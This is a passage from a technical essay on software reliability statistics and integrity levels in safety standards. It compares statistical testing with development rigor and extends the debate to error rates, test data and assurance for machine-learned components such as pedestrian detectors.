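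Littlewood and Strigini (2022) make much the same argument more briefly in *Letter to the Editor*. They complain that Daniels and Tudor mix up whether somebody misused a method, whether its assumptions fit the system, and whether there is enough evidence. They reply that a constant chance of failure is a reasonable assumption for many systems but a poor one for others, and that statisticians have more general models that don't need this assumption. They address memory between runs by referring to guidance they wrote for the European Space Agency 25 years earlier.

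Strigini and Littlewood's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997) gives several reasons why one failure makes another more likely. The first failure may leave corrupted data behind or be a sign that the computer is overloaded. In a control system, the inputs change gradually, so a program that has just met a situation it handles badly will probably still be in it a moment later. Treating successive runs like these as independent tests makes the software look more reliable than it is.

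Their remedy is a longer trial. If a spacecraft's software carries information from one maneuver to the next, the trial should be a whole mission, or a phase that does not depend on the others. Ladkin and Littlewood similarly treat everything the software receives between two resets as a single input. They accept some use of memory, provided nothing from one demand affects the next. For example, a program may store recent temperatures to work out how fast a reactor vessel is heating up.

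The remedy is sound, but it can take a long time. Suppose the 16-bit counter goes up once a minute and the operators restart the controller every three months. The counter wraps around after about 45 days, so the first trial that lasts the full three months exposes the fault. But running 3,000 such trials on one controller would take 750 years, so few testers could use them to show that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

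### Dates and other inputs that nobody noticed

Daniels and Tudor's second example is a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, which they say would give an observer a high degree of confidence in it, and then fails on 29 February 2020.

The formula gives less confidence than they suggest. After 35,040 failure-free hours, it lets us say with 95% confidence only that the program fails less often than about once in 16 months. That claim is true, since the program fails once in four years, but it is too weak even for SIL 1.

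If the fleet had a thousand copies, they would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours over the same four years, enough to support a claim in the SIL 3 band. But all thousand would then fail on the same day, and the true failure rate would be about 330 times the claimed rate.

Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake in sampling. If a program's behavior depends on the date, testers need a proper sample of all the dates on which people will use it. Ladkin adds that the date is an input, and that every future date lies outside the profile observed so far. He says the usual practice is to separate the date-dependent part of the program and analyze it without relying on its record.

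Testers who know that the date matters can set the clock to any date. If they pick 3,000 dates at random from a four-year cycle, they have an 87% chance of including a leap day. Littlewood and Strigini are therefore right that the example shows a misuse of statistics and gives no reason to abandon statistical methods.

The harder problem is finding out which inputs matter. Daniels and Tudor say that identifying everything in the environment that software depends on is very difficult, and Ladkin himself gives a good example. Experimenters in the North Sea jammed the satellite navigation signal GPS and sailed a ship through the area, and the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on it for timing.

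Ladkin concludes that developers of safety-critical software must understand exactly what goes into it and should generally avoid library code that nobody has analyzed. The statistics therefore depend partly on development rigor, because testers cannot find an input that never varied during the test by counting failures.

### A million copies for one hour

Statistically, a million copies each running for one hour count the same as one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor reply that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that the software will run for two hours, let alone for years.

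Ladkin disagrees and says that Daniels and Tudor offer no argument. He restates the comparison in trials and finds that one copy performing a million trials is the same, in every respect that matters, as a million copies performing one trial each. This is correct if each trial begins with a reset and ends within the hour. But Daniels and Tudor were talking about hours of continuous running, and they have a point there. If the counter goes up once a minute, it reaches only 60 in each of the million copies, so the test cannot reveal what happens on day 45. Strigini and Littlewood warned in 1997 that if the failure rate may change over time, every test run has to be long enough for the change to appear.

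### What Daniels and Tudor would use instead

Daniels and Tudor would rely on the process that has worked well in aviation. They would use formal methods wherever feasible, back them up with testing and simulation, and put more effort into getting the requirements right. They say formal methods are the only available techniques that can accurately predict what software will do before it runs.

Littlewood and Strigini answer that the safety record of airliners is itself statistical evidence, which Daniels and Tudor present without doing the calculation. To support their claim, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most aircraft software has achieved the required failure rate, and that it did so because developers followed the aviation guidance. Littlewood and Strigini expect that an estimate based on this evidence would still give too high a probability of catastrophic failure for the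 next aircraft type, although evidence from testing and operation could lower it.

They also distinguish between learning that software is reliable from long service and knowing it before the first flight. Littlewood estimated in 2015 that the critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours.

Formal methods, like statistical testing, depend on people foreseeing the conditions the software will meet. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. One contributing factor was a requirement that the ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. As in the 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, so a proof of the code against them would have succeeded. Formal methods can help to show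 that requirements are complete and consistent, but someone still has to foresee a landing like this one. A tester who had not foreseen it would also have left it out of the operational profile.

Doing without statistics also causes problems, and Ladkin gives the example of a colleague whose company makes software-based sensors for industrial plants. The software has not caused a failure in decades, but it predates IEC 61508 and was not developed to that standard. The company would nominally have to rewrite it before using it in a new safety-critical application, which would replace a program that has a long record with one that has hardly any. Ladkin doubts that the problem can be solved without evaluating the existing record statistically.

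### When a failure rate is valid

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper to clear up Annex D of IEC 61508, the optional annex with the table of failure-free hours. Littlewood says that they were not advocating the method for every system, only setting out what somebody must establish before using it:

- The future inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs behind the record. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" is not enough. One unusual combination of inputs could switch the software into a maintenance mode in which it does not do its job.
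- Each trial must be independent of the trials before it.
- The chance of failure must stay constant over time.
- Somebody must detect and record every failure, including any that another failure hides.
- Nothing outside the record, such as a GPS signal, may affect the result.

Unnoticed failures can greatly weaken the claim that an operating record supports. Suppose that 3,000 demands pass without a recorded failure, but operators would have noticed only one failure in ten. The record then supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 demands, rather than the one in 1,000 it would support if operators noticed every failure.

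The two sides say little about changes of version. Littlewood and Strigini do not discuss them directly. They cite a 2020 paper that Littlewood wrote with Salako and others about replacing a system with one thought to be better, but they cite it on the value of good practice as evidence. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Bishop, 2020) quotes the engineer Martyn Thomas, who would let testers keep their results after a change only if formal analysis shows that the change cannot affect reliability. This is close to Daniels and Tudor's rule, so the two sides do not seem to differ here.

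Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics, but they too would reject the sort of service history that worries Daniels and Tudor. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, a client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is more than three times the hours needed for 95% confidence that the system falls in the SIL 3 band. They still reject the claim, because each long sequence of inputs from startup to shutdown probably occurred only once, and the client cannot show that future use will follow the same distribution. The Linux kernel also deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at startup as a source of random numbers, so it does not always start in the same state.

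Daniels and Tudor, for their part, concede that assuming a constant chance of failure might be justified for a simple software interlock with no memory. The dispute is therefore about the many systems that are more complicated than an interlock and simpler than an operating system.

Nuclear shutdown systems are the best-established case. Ladkin reports that British civil nuclear regulations require statistical evaluation of emergency systems, and Bishop confirms that the industry uses statistical testing. Ladkin describes a simplified device that monitors a single signal. If the signal stays high for a set time, the device triggers a shutdown and then clears all its memory. Real demands may be a year apart, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent.

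Littlewood and Strigini give the Sizewell B reactor as an example. Its main software-based protection system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this limit. By the formula, about 4,600 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence. So the claim that software has no failure rate is too strong, although nobody has validly measured a rate for most software.

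### Whether a learned component's errors are random or systematic

The pedestrian detector got 100 of its 10,000 test images wrong. Its parameters are fixed after training, so if the computer executes it deterministically, the same image always produces the same answer. Repeating the test, on the same copy or a second one, would produce the same 100 errors.

Under ISO 26262, an error is systematic if it follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. The detector's errors fit that description. The survey *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reaches the same view using IEC 61508 and compares a biased data set to an ordinary software bug, though it notes that the standard does not explicitly address machine learning.

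*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes the opposite view, that machine learning is stochastic by nature and its models therefore have random errors too. It connects these errors with variance, which is how much a model would change if it were trained on a different sample of data. This randomness affects which model the developers end up with, but once they have chosen one and fixed its parameters, its errors are no more random than those of hand-written software.

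Much of this confusion comes from the word "random". In the safety standards, it describes a cause, such as wear in a relay, whereas in statistics it describes uncertainty about when something will happen. The detector's errors have systematic causes, but their timing is random because nobody knows which images the camera will deliver next.

Like any faulty program, a machine-learnt model will make the same mistake in the same situation in every car that runs the same version, so an identical spare is no backup. Because those situations arise at random times, engineers can estimate an error rate and use it in a risk calculation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a model that detects signs in images. The paper describes the model as deterministic and systematic, yet its fault tree represents each missed sign as a random failure with a constant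 probability.

Unlike most safety software, the detector makes errors often enough to count. Its developers know of 100 errors and may release it anyway, with an estimated error rate of 1%, whereas a run of tests without failures gives the developers of a valve controller only an upper limit on its failure rate. It is hard to maintain that deterministic software cannot have an error rate when the detector's developers have measured one. If determinism does not rule out an error rate for the detector, it does not rule one out for the controller either.

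Existing standards set no numerical targets for software because it fails systematically, but systematic faults still add to the failure rate of the whole system. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore proposes a numerical target for the learned component, which engineers would derive from the target for the whole safety function.

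Engineers still have to relate errors per image to dangerous failures. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) separates an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, which it defines as a complete loss of the component's ability to do its job. That definition is too narrow for a safety function, because a detector that works most of the time can still miss a child. The paper's more useful proposal is to replace the measured error rate in the risk analysis with an upper bound on the errors to expect on new data.

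Any such number depends on the same conditions as a failure rate for written software, and for the detector, representative inputs and independence carry most of the weight. Suppose that it makes errors on 1% of images in clear weather and 10% in snow. If 5% of the images in use show snow, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

In a city where 30% of them do, it is 3.7% with the same detector. Strigini and Littlewood recommended calculations of this kind in 1997 because they let engineers predict reliability in a new environment without new tests, provided the engineers know how common each condition is and the error rate within each condition stays the same. Developers can vary a valve controller's pressure reading across its full range, but nobody can list all the conditions that affect a camera image.

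Independence between failures matters both in the test and on the road. Suppose a car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in any of five successive images, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five would be one in ten billion. But if the detector misses the pedestrian because of a dark coat, the coat is in all five images, and that chance could be close to 1%. The 2025 paper therefore gives consistent failure across the whole sequence as its worst case.

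The test set can have the same problem. Ten thousand images may come from 100 video clips of 100 frames each. If all the frames in a clip succeed or fail together, 100 errors mean that one clip in 100 failed, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

Developers have more control over the version. They can freeze the parameters and run the old test set on each new release, although a component that keeps learning in use never has a fixed version to test. Errors are also fairly easy to detect during testing, because the test images have labels. Images captured on the road have no labels, so if a detector misses a pedestrian and the car drives past, nobody will count the error unless someone reviews the video.

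## Why some machine learning developers set integrity levels aside

Developers who have measured their pedestrian detector's error rate may wonder why a standard still requires rigorous development. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain that ISO 26262 rests on the principle that enough rigor in development can reduce the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This principle does not require developers to measure an error rate.

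Machine learning developers who set integrity levels aside do not accept that developing a system to ASIL D shows that it fails rarely enough. They also do not accept that functions with a higher level must receive more development work.

RTCA and Redmill also reject the inference from an integrity level to a failure rate, but neither wants to abolish the levels. Developers who also skip the work a level requires therefore need further reasons. They have to show that this work does little for a learned component, or that something else does the job better. They cannot argue that software has no failure rate, because they want to replace the level with a measured error rate.

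### Who holds the view

The view came up in April 2024 at a seminar on autonomous systems at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. The participants were researchers and engineers from aviation, car making, machine learning and safety engineering. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that some experts there expected developers, for the foreseeable future, to establish the integrity of systems with learned components by experiment rather than by following an accepted standard of rigor in training and testing. The organizers attributed no statements to individuals, so readers can't tell who these experts were or how many held this view. The experts were predicting what developers would do, and some of them may have wished it were otherwise.

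Another session at the seminar described current practice similarly. Engineers argued for the safety of learned components from test evidence alone and had no established framework for arguing from the development process.

Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the robotaxi developers Waymo and Cruise mainly promoted positive risk balance, the criterion that a vehicle does less harm overall than human drivers would. This criterion does not use integrity levels, but a company could promote it in public and still develop its brake controllers to ASIL D.

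A developer might drop the levels for everything, keep them for hardware and conventional software and exempt only the learned components, or not mention them. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a company that exempts only its detector still does the full ASIL D work on the software that applies the brakes. The Dagstuhl discussion was mostly about the second position, as participants asked how to build a system with a high SIL out of learned components with a low SIL or none. Koopman and Widen's remark about Waymo and Cruise is consistent with all three.

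Neither account names a developer who would abandon the levels altogether. Both describe other people's practice, so they are weak evidence of how common the view is. A company's own safety case would be much better evidence.

Some developers may never have considered the levels. The most important finding of the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures. According to the report, machine learning researchers tend to look for solutions that work in many environments, and they usually assume somebody has already collected the data. Safety engineers start from a particular environment and its hazards, and they want requirements for what data to collect. The report also found that the two groups hardly interact, and that machine learning researchers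 seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks.

That judgment about a whole field has exceptions. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025), a talk by a machine learning researcher, begins with ways to fit machine learning into traditional safety engineering.

### Methods written for readable code

The levels work through tables of recommended methods, and many of these methods suppose that somebody wrote the software and somebody else can read it. Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement to see what would carry over to a component trained on labeled data. They count 83 methods. They assume that developers use machine learning only for individual components, or units, inside an architecture that programmers designed. On that assumption, 31 methods for architecture, integration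 and final testing need no special treatment. They give no totals for the rest, but their comments sort into three groups, with a few borderline cases:

| Methods | Number | Apply unchanged | Need adapting | Do not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Error detection | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error handling | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Notations for unit design | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
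| Principles of unit design | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unit verification | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Unit testing | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Code coverage measures | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Architecture, integration and final tests | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 44 | 20 | 19 |

53% of the methods apply unchanged, 24% need adapting and 23% do not apply. These figures overstate how well the standard fits machine learning, because most of the methods that apply concern the conventional software around the learned component. Without those 31 methods, the shares are 25%, 38% and 37%.

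Salay and colleagues had sorted the 34 unit-level methods a year earlier and found that about 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. They also found that the highly recommended methods that apply unchanged are mostly for the lower ASILs, so developers get the least help from the standard at the levels with the greatest risk.

The design principle that forbids using the same variable name for two purposes has no meaning in a neural network. In a walk-through, colleagues explain to each other what each part of the code does, but they can't do this for a network's millions of parameters. Fault injection can still be used, because testers can alter some of the parameters at random and see how this affects the detector.

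Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how much verification and testing would remain if a component lacked either a written specification or an implementation that people can interpret. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four ASILs:

| What the component lacks | Verification that remains | Testing that remains |
|---|---|---|
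| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| An interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but lacking both cannot leave more of the verification or testing possible than lacking one. At most 26% of the verification and 52% of the testing would therefore remain, unless the developers find substitutes. A developer can fairly ask what "developed to ASIL D" would mean if three quarters of the verification is impossible.

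Safety engineers reply that when a method does not apply, the risk it addressed is still there. If nobody can inspect a detector, it is no less likely to miss a child, and the team has one less way of finding out. Some of the 19 methods are unnecessary for a trained network. Limiting the use of pointers, for example, prevents a kind of programming mistake that such a network cannot contain. But inspection looks for bad logic of any kind, which a network can have.

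Salay and Czarnecki themselves keep the principle of matching rigor to risk. They would first ask whether the function needs machine learning. If the car only has to avoid hitting things, the requirement can be "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which programmers can fully specify and implement with radar and lidar (laser distance sensing). They cannot do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters".

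The Dagstuhl participants argued, more basically, for caution because engineers have no tested theory of how learned models work and go wrong. Engineers have such a theory for conventional software, so they know what to control in it. The participants would therefore restrict learned models, for now, to functions where a failure does little harm.

This argument also supports the developers' position. If nobody knows which development steps make a learned component safer, nobody can say which extra steps ASIL D should require. Both sides agree that this theory is missing, but without it the engineers would hold back and the developers would rely on tests.

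Driverless cars also complicate the grading itself. Koopman and Widen point out that an ASIL depends partly on controllability, the driver's ability to avoid the harm. Without a driver, the hazard rated S1/E4/C2 would be rated C3 instead, and its level would rise from ASIL A to ASIL B. This problem is easy enough to fix, so it is a poor reason to give up the grades.

### Data in place of a specification

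In conventional development, an assessor can trace a hazard through the requirements and the design to the code that deals with it. For example, if a valve must open at 2.6 bar, a line of code compares the pressure with 2.6. In machine learning, a requirement to identify pedestrians leads to a collection of images and a set of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to that requirement.

The National Academies say that the data specify what a learned component should do, but always incompletely, because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between its examples. For instance, if the examples include pedestrians at 10 and 20 meters, it should also recognize one at 15.

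A written specification covers cases that nobody listed. For example, "Open at 2.6 bar or above" applies to infinitely many pressures. Salay and Czarnecki therefore argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. They also argue that training does not count as verification, because it fits the model to the examples in that set.

The missing specification is hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki tried describing a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing upright, but that leaves out a person in a wheelchair. "Less than 8 feet tall" includes nearly every pedestrian, but also dogs and mailboxes. Defining a pedestrian by arms and legs also requires defining an arm in terms of pixels.

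Developers who set the levels aside therefore regard tracing as mostly paperwork. A document that links the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a data set shows that somebody collected images of pedestrians, but only a test can show whether the detector recognizes them.

The National Academies agree that verification has to rely on testing. Mathematicians can prove a few narrow properties of a network, for example that its answer stays the same if the pixels change by less than a set amount. But these methods do not work on large networks, and the properties are far from what a safety engineer wants to know. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says it is an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

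Testing can miss a lot if nobody has thought about the data. The National Academies describe a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. If the bears in the test images also stood in snow, the system would have scored highly.

Engineers therefore reply that the data need requirements of their own. A requirement for images of bears without snow and dogs in snow would have exposed the mistake. The National Academies want developers to specify how much data to collect and how the data must vary, and a separate team to set its own requirements for the test data. The Dagstuhl participants also treated the missing link between requirements and data as a problem to solve. Overall, they concluded that learned components need more rigor in existing processes and some new methods.

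The reply is a good one, but it does not restore the evidence developers had when they could trace a requirement to a line of code and see how the program met it. Tracing a requirement to a set of snowy images shows only that the team considered snow.

### Errors that can be counted

Some developers have counted their detector's errors and see no need for an integrity level as a proxy for its failure rate. A regulator may support them. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a 2023 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that a European Union Aviation Safety Agency document accepts failure rates for machine learning models. According to the post, this contradicts the agency's position that software has no failure rate.

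ISO 26262's treatment of known errors also suits learned components badly. Salay and Czarnecki explain that at every ASIL, a team must treat each test-set failure as serious and assess it carefully. That is reasonable for an ordinary program, because programmers can correct it for any input they know about. But the detector has 100 known failures, and retraining it to remove some may well introduce others. For hardware, the standard allows a very low but nonzero failure rate, because nobody can eliminate random failures. Developers who offer a measured error rate are in effect asking for the same treatment for learned components.

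Engineers answer that these errors can be counted only because they are so common. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled photographs, whereas critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They call this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

The first figure in this comparison is per image, while targets like the second are normally per hour. The objection still holds when both are per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the detector gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 360 errors an hour, or 36 billion in 100 million hours. A car that met the upper limit of SIL 4 could have one dangerous failure in that time. Nearly all of the errors would therefore have to be harmless, such as losing a distant pedestrian for a tenth of a second. The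 developers have not measured how often an error leads to danger, and that rate is as hard to measure as it is for any other software.

A vehicle can also fail when its detector is right. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi's sensors detected both halves, but its software tracked only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the back half. A count of the detector's errors would not include this crash. The Dagstuhl participants said more generally that safety belongs to a whole system, and that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction.

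An engineer would be wrong to ignore a measured error rate in favor of an ASIL, but that rate is not the number that the ASIL was a substitute for.

### Improvement through data and retraining

A developer with money for one improvement to the detector could pay for a formal inspection or for another 100,000 images. Many would buy the images, because they can measure the benefit. The National Academies describe the learning curve, which plots a component's accuracy against the amount of training data. These curves are often regular enough for designers to choose a target accuracy and estimate how much data they need to reach it.

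If the detector's error rate halves each time the developers quadruple their data, and it is 1% with 100,000 images, they can expect 0.5% with 400,000 images and 0.1% with 10 million. Nobody can predict in the same way how much formal inspections would lower the error rate.

Developers also have to keep retraining after release. The National Academies call roads an open world, where new kinds of vehicles and objects keep appearing. They say systems in such places need a continuing cycle in which developers detect what is new, collect data on it and retrain the component. If every retrained version needs months of assurance work before release, cars will keep making the old detector's mistakes during those months.

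This is probably the most persuasive reason when the target is low or moderate, but it weakens as the target gets stricter. On the same curve, an error rate of one in a million would take 10 trillion images. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could ever make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, because inputs can vary in far too many ways.

The curve is also an average over common and rare cases. The National Academies explain that learning methods tend to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the overall error rate can fall while the detector still misses people lying in the road. Someone has to decide that those cases matter and look for them. The National Academies also note that people who label images sometimes omit or misplace boxes, which can damage the detector's performance. Choosing rare cases and checking labels are part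 of development rigor, even though the existing tables do not mention them, so data and process are not entirely separate alternatives.

Some faults have nothing to do with data. Koopman and Widen cite a driving automation system that its developers programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which is illegal and led to a recall. More training images would not have helped, and the system would have passed a test against its developers' intentions. Somebody had to read the requirement and object to it. Koopman (2024) makes the general point in a set of slides that testing alone does not create safe software.

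## What test results, simulation and field records can show

A developer who wants to set an integrity level aside can offer test results, a reliability model, simulated driving or a record of real driving. These kinds of evidence support very different failure rates, and each depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

### A perfect score on 10,000 images

Suppose the pedestrian detector improves so much that it misses nobody in 10,000 test images that each show a pedestrian. If the images are independent, the formula for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence that its miss rate on such images is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, with a pedestrian always in view, that bound still allows up to about 11 missed images an hour.

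If every missed image were dangerous, the upper limit of SIL 4 would allow one miss in 3.6 trillion images. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 11 trillion images without a miss.

The images are also unlikely to be independent if they come from video, since a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour moves only 1.4 meters between successive images. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, 10,000 successive images show only 200 pedestrians. Counting each pedestrian as one trial, 200 trials without a miss give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the chance of missing a pedestrian, 50 times the bound per image.

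Most missed images do no harm, so an engineer also has to work out how often a miss leads to danger. Suppose that the car passes 100 pedestrians an hour, that one in 1,000 of them would be hit unless the car braked, and that the detector misses 1.5% of pedestrians for the whole approach:

100 × 0.001 × 0.015 = 0.0015 dangerous failures per hour

That is 150 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The first two figures are invented, but a real analysis needs figures like them, which a test on held-out images does not provide. Multiplying the two assumes they are independent. Someone lying in the road is both in the car's path and hard to recognize, so the true rate could be much higher than the product.

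### Images unlike the test set

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the error rates of well-known AI models with the failure rates that people associate with integrity levels. Lohn admits that treating the levels as failure rates does the standards a disservice, but he wants to give AI designers a rough idea of the scale of the problem. When he wrote, the best image classifiers got more than 1% of ImageNet photographs wrong even with five guesses at each. That error rate is in the SIL 1 band for a function in occasional use. Lohn gives the rate for DAL D, the second-lowest aviation level, as less than one failure in 1,000 hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet it. Lohn's calculation counts every wrong answer as a failure and does not estimate how many of the errors would be dangerous.

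Lohn disputes both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works very well on familiar inputs and breaks down on unfamiliar ones. The error rates above are for familiar inputs, and they are already far too high for a critical system. To test how AI handles unfamiliar inputs, he degraded 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. He ran five standard neural networks on them without retraining.

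Accuracy mostly fell gradually, although the pattern depended on the network and the kind of damage. Two networks lost comparatively little accuracy with changes in brightness, and two others with noise. All five were less accurate when many small patches covered the picture, as falling snow might, than when one large patch covered the same area.

Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. They give the percentage of words that the system and human listeners got wrong:

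| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (1992 test) | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Speakers with Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

Lohn notes that the system's developers may have trained it on similar accents and noise, so these recordings do not reliably test how it handles unfamiliar inputs. He also did not test people on the photographs for comparison.

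A gradual decline is useful to engineers because they can measure the error rate at each strength of blur or snow and weight it by how often that strength occurs. But whether a decline counts as gradual depends on the target error rate. An extra 0.1 percentage points makes little difference when the error rate is 1%, but it would raise an error rate of one in a million about a thousandfold.

Lohn suggests that certifiers might need a new kind of SIL for unfamiliar inputs. They would sort inputs into rough grades by how far they are from the training data, estimate how often each grade occurs and set an acceptable failure rate for each. He argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs during use would not be enough, because a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. His scheme is sensible, but certifiers would still have to estimate how often the car meets conditions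 its developers did not foresee.

### Why more images may not help

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that for most tasks, collecting more images to cover more conditions cannot make the error estimate reliable, because the usual statistics require a random sample and image data sets are hardly ever random. The people who build these data sets choose categories and fill each one with whatever a search engine or a photographer supplies, so a photograph that nobody took or uploaded has no chance of being included.

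They use a formula from survey statistics for the average squared difference between a model's accuracy on the test set and its true accuracy:

mean squared error = ρ² × (N − 1) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images the model could be given and n is the number in the test set. The variance σ² measures how much correctness varies between images and is at most 1/4. The correlation ρ measures whether the images in the test set tend to be easier or harder for the model than the rest (strictly, the formula uses the average of ρ²). In a random sample ρ averages zero, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. In any other sample ρ is unknown, and testers cannot work it out from the test set alone. The error could then be as large as about σ², however many images they collect.

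In one calculation, Goldman and Tsotsos assume a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists would call small. A test set containing half of all possible images would then typically be off by up to 5 percentage points, no better than a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that even this accuracy requires at least half of all possible images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ if there are 10²⁰.

That conclusion is too strong. By the paper's own limit on ρ², a test set of a million images out of 10²⁰ cannot have a correlation above one in ten million, so 0.1 is impossible for any realistic test set. The paper's main point still holds, because a correlation of one in 100 million could make the million-image test result wrong by up to 5 percentage points.

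Adding more test images does not correct a bias in how they were collected. Suppose that 2% of the images a car meets are hard, such as images of people in dark coats at night, and that the detector misses half of the hard images and none of the others. Its true error rate is 1%. If the collectors are half as likely to include a hard image as an easy one, only about 1% of the test images are hard, and the measured error rate is about 0.5%, whether the test uses ten thousand images or ten billion.

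If engineers know that no kind of image is underrepresented by more than a factor of ten, the true error rate is at most ten times the rate in the test, so the example's bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000. They need knowledge from outside the test to justify the factor, and no factor accounts for images that had no chance of being included. Survey researchers can correct their samples against a census, but Goldman and Tsotsos point out that no equivalent exists for images.

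A hospital can test a model on every X-ray it took in a year. Those X-rays amount to a random sample if the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year. The result applies only to that hospital unless someone shows that other hospitals' X-rays are similar.

A company with a driverless fleet can approximate this by drawing images at random from its own cars' cameras and paying people to label them. It must still assume that next year's streets will resemble this year's, and it can collect the sample only after its cars are on the road. The argument is therefore very strong against data sets collected from the internet and weaker against data sets sampled by a company that already has a large fleet.

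Goldman and Tsotsos prefer to judge a model by how it reaches its decisions rather than by its accuracy. This approach would be attractive if engineers could inspect a large network well enough to apply it.

### Models that combine usage with robustness

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) report that the industry had not agreed on which methods are enough to evaluate a learned component in a safety-critical system. They conclude that a sound safety argument must combine numbers with qualitative reasoning and that developers must keep revising it after release.

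One way to get more out of a limited test set is to test around each example as well as on it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this in four steps. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input from each cell occurs in use, and estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the model gets wrong. They then add up the cells:

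λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The operational profile gives Opᵢ, the probability that the next input comes from cell i, and λᵢ is the model's error rate inside that cell. The total λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input.

Their simplest example uses points on a square, each of which belongs to one of two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points of different classes are about 0.004 apart, so Dong and colleagues make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 cells, and assume that every point in a cell belongs to the same class. They estimate the operational profile by smoothing the collected points into a continuous distribution, and the error rate in each cell by running the model on random points from it. They repeat this on a sparse and a dense data set:

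| Data set | Error on held-out test | Estimated λ | Upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The estimates rest on seven assumptions:

- Points of different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
- The data represent the operational profile.
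- All points in a small enough cell belong to the same class.
- In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent of each other.
- For images, where there are too many cells to test them all, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of them.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold, because developers usually balance their training data between categories. The fourth assumption lets them deal with cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the right answer in those cells, so they treat the model's most common answer at random points in the cell as correct. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts all its answers there as right.

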